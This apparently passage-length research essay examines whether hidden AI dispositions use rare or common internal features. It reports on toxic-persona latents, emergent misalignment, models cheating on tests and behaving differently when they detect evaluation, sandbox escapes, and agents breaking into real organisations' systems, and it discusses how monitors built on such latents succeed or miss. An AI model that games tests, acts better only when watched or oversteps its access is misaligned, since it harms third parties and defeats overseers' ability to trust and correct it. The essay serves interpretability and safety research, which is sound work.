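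In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues found such directions more directly. They started from a description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and compared the model's activations when it did and did not show the trait. Changes in a trait after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along its direction. Researchers have to name the trait before using this method, but its rarity in ordinary text doesn't matter because they can prompt the model to show it.

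### How rare is the toxic persona?

The SAE for GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents and allowed 64 to be active per token, so the average latent is active on about one token in 33,000. The toxic persona latent could be active much less often than that, but the training procedure treated a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. A latent just frequent enough to avoid this would still have been active about 13,600 times in the 136 billion training tokens, whereas a secret phrase might never occur in ordinary text.

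Many of the ten latents also stay active over long stretches of a document, which makes them easier for an SAE to learn than features active on a single token. Vetter and colleagues traced the features that controlled misalignment in their models back to one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Themes that recur in a sample of this size cannot be extremely rare in pre-training data.

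This evidence counts against the claim that a context-dependent disposition is a rare feature. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had no general tendency to give malicious answers, but it had already learned the feature that best controls this tendency from ordinary fiction and news. How rarely a model shows a behaviour in use is therefore poor evidence of how rare the underlying features were in training.

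The triggered variant is a partial exception. The fine-tuned model has to recognise the trigger and connect it to the misaligned character, and only the character is likely to be a common feature. On prompts without the trigger, the latent for that character should be about as active as before fine-tuning, so comparing average activations on the 44 prompts would reveal little.

An auditor with the fine-tuning data would be better placed, because those data contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues tried their comparison on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, though for models without a trigger. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the 100 whose activation increased most. An auditor could read the examples for 100 latents, but it would be harder to decide which latents cause harm, because the researchers' steering test required knowing what kind of misbehaviour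 to look for.

### Warning signs before the behaviour

A persona latent can reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona latent was already substantially more active at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems. That model had a misalignment score of zero, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

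These are the best results so far for finding an unplanted disposition in a model's internals before it shows in tests. However, the researchers already knew which latent to watch because they had studied openly misaligned models. The same latent stayed mostly inactive in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of those models gave a few misaligned answers. One, fine-tuned on harmless Python functions, gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the misaligned answers came from general incoherence rather than a misaligned character. A monitor that relied on the toxic persona latent would still have missed them.

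### Behaving differently in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters for safety when the model also behaves differently as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November, reports a sudden increase in this effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment used a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one change to a prompt, and peralice calls it very tentative.

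Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness inside several of its models. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, made latents related to evaluations more active, including one for AI safety. The researchers steered the model against these latents and also used directions obtained by contrasting descriptions of a scenario as fictional or real. Both kinds of steering made the model less likely to mention that it might be in a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects of this suppression in honeypots and in longer audit conversations.

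A model can also treat a situation as a test without writing this down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that researchers used in 2026 to find such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Unlike an SAE, this method does not need a separate latent for each feature, because a sentence can combine common words to describe a rare state. But it still needs an activation in which that state is present, and training does not directly reward true descriptions.

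Suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested can change how it behaves as well as what it writes about tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal awareness of being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. Steering against this awareness made the model more willing to help users with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from developers, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with the steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

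Results for the newest model are harder to interpret. Anthropic released it in November 2026 in two versions with different safeguards, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, interpretability tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The rates were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

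Models that suspect a test more often can also behave better for other reasons. Anthropic put six models through more than 1,700 scenarios in weakened sandboxes, which are closed environments that a model could escape. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four newest models misused what they found outside in at most 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. They also raised the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were more careful because they suspected a test or because training had made them so.

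Evaluation awareness does not look like a rare feature either, since it is common in the analyst's sample and probably uses representations of exams, experiments and fiction that training on ordinary text constantly reinforces. If a model misbehaves only when its situation seems real, the trigger appears often in ordinary use but rarely in tests. An analyst has many examples from which to find the representation of being in a test but seldom sees what the model does without it, which is the reverse of the difficulty with a secret phrase.

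Steering against that representation can imitate the missing situation, but the method is only as good as the imitation. If a model becomes more compliant with misuse after steering, it may no longer be treating the situation as a test, or the steering may have weakened its caution in general. Steering by the same amount along unrelated directions would help to separate these explanations.

### Rare behaviour in the records

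In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four such incidents, or fewer than one in 100 million, and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts had found three of the four, or one in 47,000. A behaviour that is extremely rare overall can thus be much more common in the situation that brings it about.

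Inspecting the models' features beforehand would probably not have revealed this danger. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a target, so features for hacking would have been active in successful, harmless runs too. In the incident with an early version of Opus 4.6, the model considered that its target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of written reasoning, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The problem was that the model mostly left out this consideration, and a list of features can't show such an omission unless the analyst has a situation in which the consideration should have come up.

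Internal features were more useful in the training of Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes on its system card, describes a pipeline that monitored samples of training transcripts with SAE latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the pipeline flagged transcripts in which a latent was active at the 99th percentile. In one flagged episode, a latent for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying files to get around a problem with deleting them.

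This latent presumably responds to guilt in all sorts of text, so the unusual behaviour again came with a common feature. The feature helped only once the behaviour had occurred in a transcript. Before that, it would have shown only that the model can represent guilt. Once the behaviour has occurred, the feature can narrow the search for it. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 100,000 and always puts a latent's activation in its top 1%, reviewers can read only that 1%, and one in 1,000 of those transcripts will contain the behaviour. They still need a sample large enough to include it.

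### Why the known cases lean towards common features

Emergent misalignment and evaluation awareness both involve features that are common enough for current tools to find. This could mean that most dispositions use common features, or only that researchers have not yet discovered the dispositions that use rare ones.

Suppose a model has 10 dispositions that rely on common features and 100 that rely on rare ones. If tools find 80% of the first group and 1% of the second, researchers will on average discover eight from the first and one from the second. Almost all the known dispositions will then rely on common features, although only about a tenth of the total do. Finding more cases with the same tools would not correct this bias.

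Researchers also tend to examine behaviour that is already visible. Wang and colleagues point out that their audit was fairly easy. They already knew of the misbehaviour, had prompts that elicited it and could recognise it with an automatic grader. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misaligned representations were probably among the largest changes in the model. Long and varied training could produce a disposition whose features are just as common in ordinary text but change little compared with everything else that training altered.

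Experiments with planted dispositions partly avoid this problem, since researchers can count the ones a tool misses. But because researchers choose which dispositions to plant, these experiments can't show how many of each kind arise by accident.

### Does complex behaviour need common features?

One reply to this objection holds whichever dispositions researchers have found. To sabotage a software project unnoticed, a model has to understand the code, predict what reviewers will check and plan over many steps. Training could hardly build separate versions of these abilities for use on one input in a million. A disposition to sabotage would therefore have to use the same knowledge and planning as the model's ordinary work, which the model uses often.

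This is convincing as a claim about the abilities. It fits the finding that a tiny change to the weights can produce malicious answers on many subjects, and it explains why training on insecure code would strengthen an existing character instead of building a new one. It applies less well to simple actions, such as copying a password into a reply, which requires hardly any planning but could cause serious damage.

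The reply also doesn't show that the trigger is a common feature. In the triggered version of emergent misalignment, a condition that may never occur in ordinary text sets off broad, complex misbehaviour, much as the Gaperon triggers redirect existing language circuits. A condition such as "this task is real and nobody will review it" could be a rare combination of common features, like writing about tax in verse.

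Common features are easier to find, but their activity is weaker evidence of any particular disposition. Suppose a feature for a misaligned character is active in one conversation in 1,000, mostly because users ask for fiction, while a hidden disposition activates it in one in a million. A monitor that flags every activation will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Analysts could remove many of these by excluding conversations in which the user asked for a villain, but they would then miss the disposition if its trigger appears in such requests.

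A common feature is more useful for control when the model's other work depends on it less. Subtracting the toxic persona reduced misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, because few of an assistant's tasks require that persona. Removing the ability to plan would stop ordinary work too, just as removing the French direction would stop a model from answering French speakers.
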